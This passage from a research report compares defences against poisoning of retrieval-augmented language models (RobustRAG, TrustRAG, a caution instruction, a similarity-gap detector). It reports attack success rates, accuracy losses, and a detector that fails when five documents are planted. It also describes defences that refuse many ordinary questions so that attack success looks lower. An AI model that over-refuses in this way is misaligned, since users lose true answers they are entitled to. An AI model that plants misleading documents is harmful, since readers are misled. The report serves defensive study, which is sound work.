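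|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 42 |
| RobustRAG, keyword version | 42 | 20 |
| TrustRAG | 46 | 7 |
| Instruction to be cautious | 70 | 55 |

RobustRAG looks slightly better than TrustRAG by string matching but clearly worse by the judge's count. The instruction to be cautious did not help under either measure, and on HotpotQA it made results considerably worse, raising the judge's count from 35 to 61. Jeripity Venkata's instruction to ignore the document worked far better on GPT-5.5 and Claude, but only partly on Llama 4. The effect of a warning in the prompt may depend on its wording and on how well the model follows instructions.

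These defences worsen performance on ordinary questions. To measure this, Dahal and Xiong ran each defence on 200 questions from Natural Questions without planted documents and had the judge compare the answers with the reference answers.

| Defence | Right | Wrong | Judge uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 42 | 66 |
| RobustRAG, keyword version | 71 | 52 | 77 |
| TrustRAG | 45 | 16 | 139 |
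| Instruction to be cautious | 83 | 61 | 56 |

Of the 92 questions that the system answered correctly without a defense, it got at least 17 (18%) wrong with RobustRAG. On HotpotQA, it got at least 5 of 87 wrong. The smaller loss on HotpotQA is somewhat surprising, because its questions need facts from more than one passage and RobustRAG may put those passages in different groups.

How much TrustRAG reduces accuracy is unknown, because its true accuracy on these questions could be anywhere from 22.5%, if all the uncertain answers were wrong, to 92%, if they were all right. The uncertainty may be a bad sign, since a vague answer is hard to grade and of little use to the person who asked. The judge was also less reliable on correctness than on whether an answer endorsed the target, so even its firm verdicts on correctness should be read with caution.

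Some defences try to detect planted documents before the model reads them. Dahal and Xiong tested detectors that look for unusual patterns in the retriever's similarity scores, such as a large gap between one text and the rest. They set the threshold so that the system would refuse about 1% of ordinary questions. With one planted document, the gap detector stopped 59 of 60 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded on HotpotQA, and 32 of 64 on Natural Questions. With five, it stopped none of 96 on HotpotQA and one of 92 on Natural Questions. Five planted texts can fill the whole context, so probably no single one stands out. Testing a defence with only one number of planted documents can therefore make it look more effective than it is.

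Refusals complicate all of these comparisons, because a system that refuses every question has an attack success rate of zero. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge*, a study from November 2026, makes this point about defences that decline to answer when the evidence looks doubtful. Its review of earlier work found no paper that reported the share of refusals. If a defence cuts successful attacks from 60 to 5 in 100 by refusing 80 questions, it protects the user from most false answers but gives few true ones. Researchers could see how much of the protection comes from refusing by counting right answers, the attacker's target answers, other wrong answers and refusals separately, with and without planted documents.
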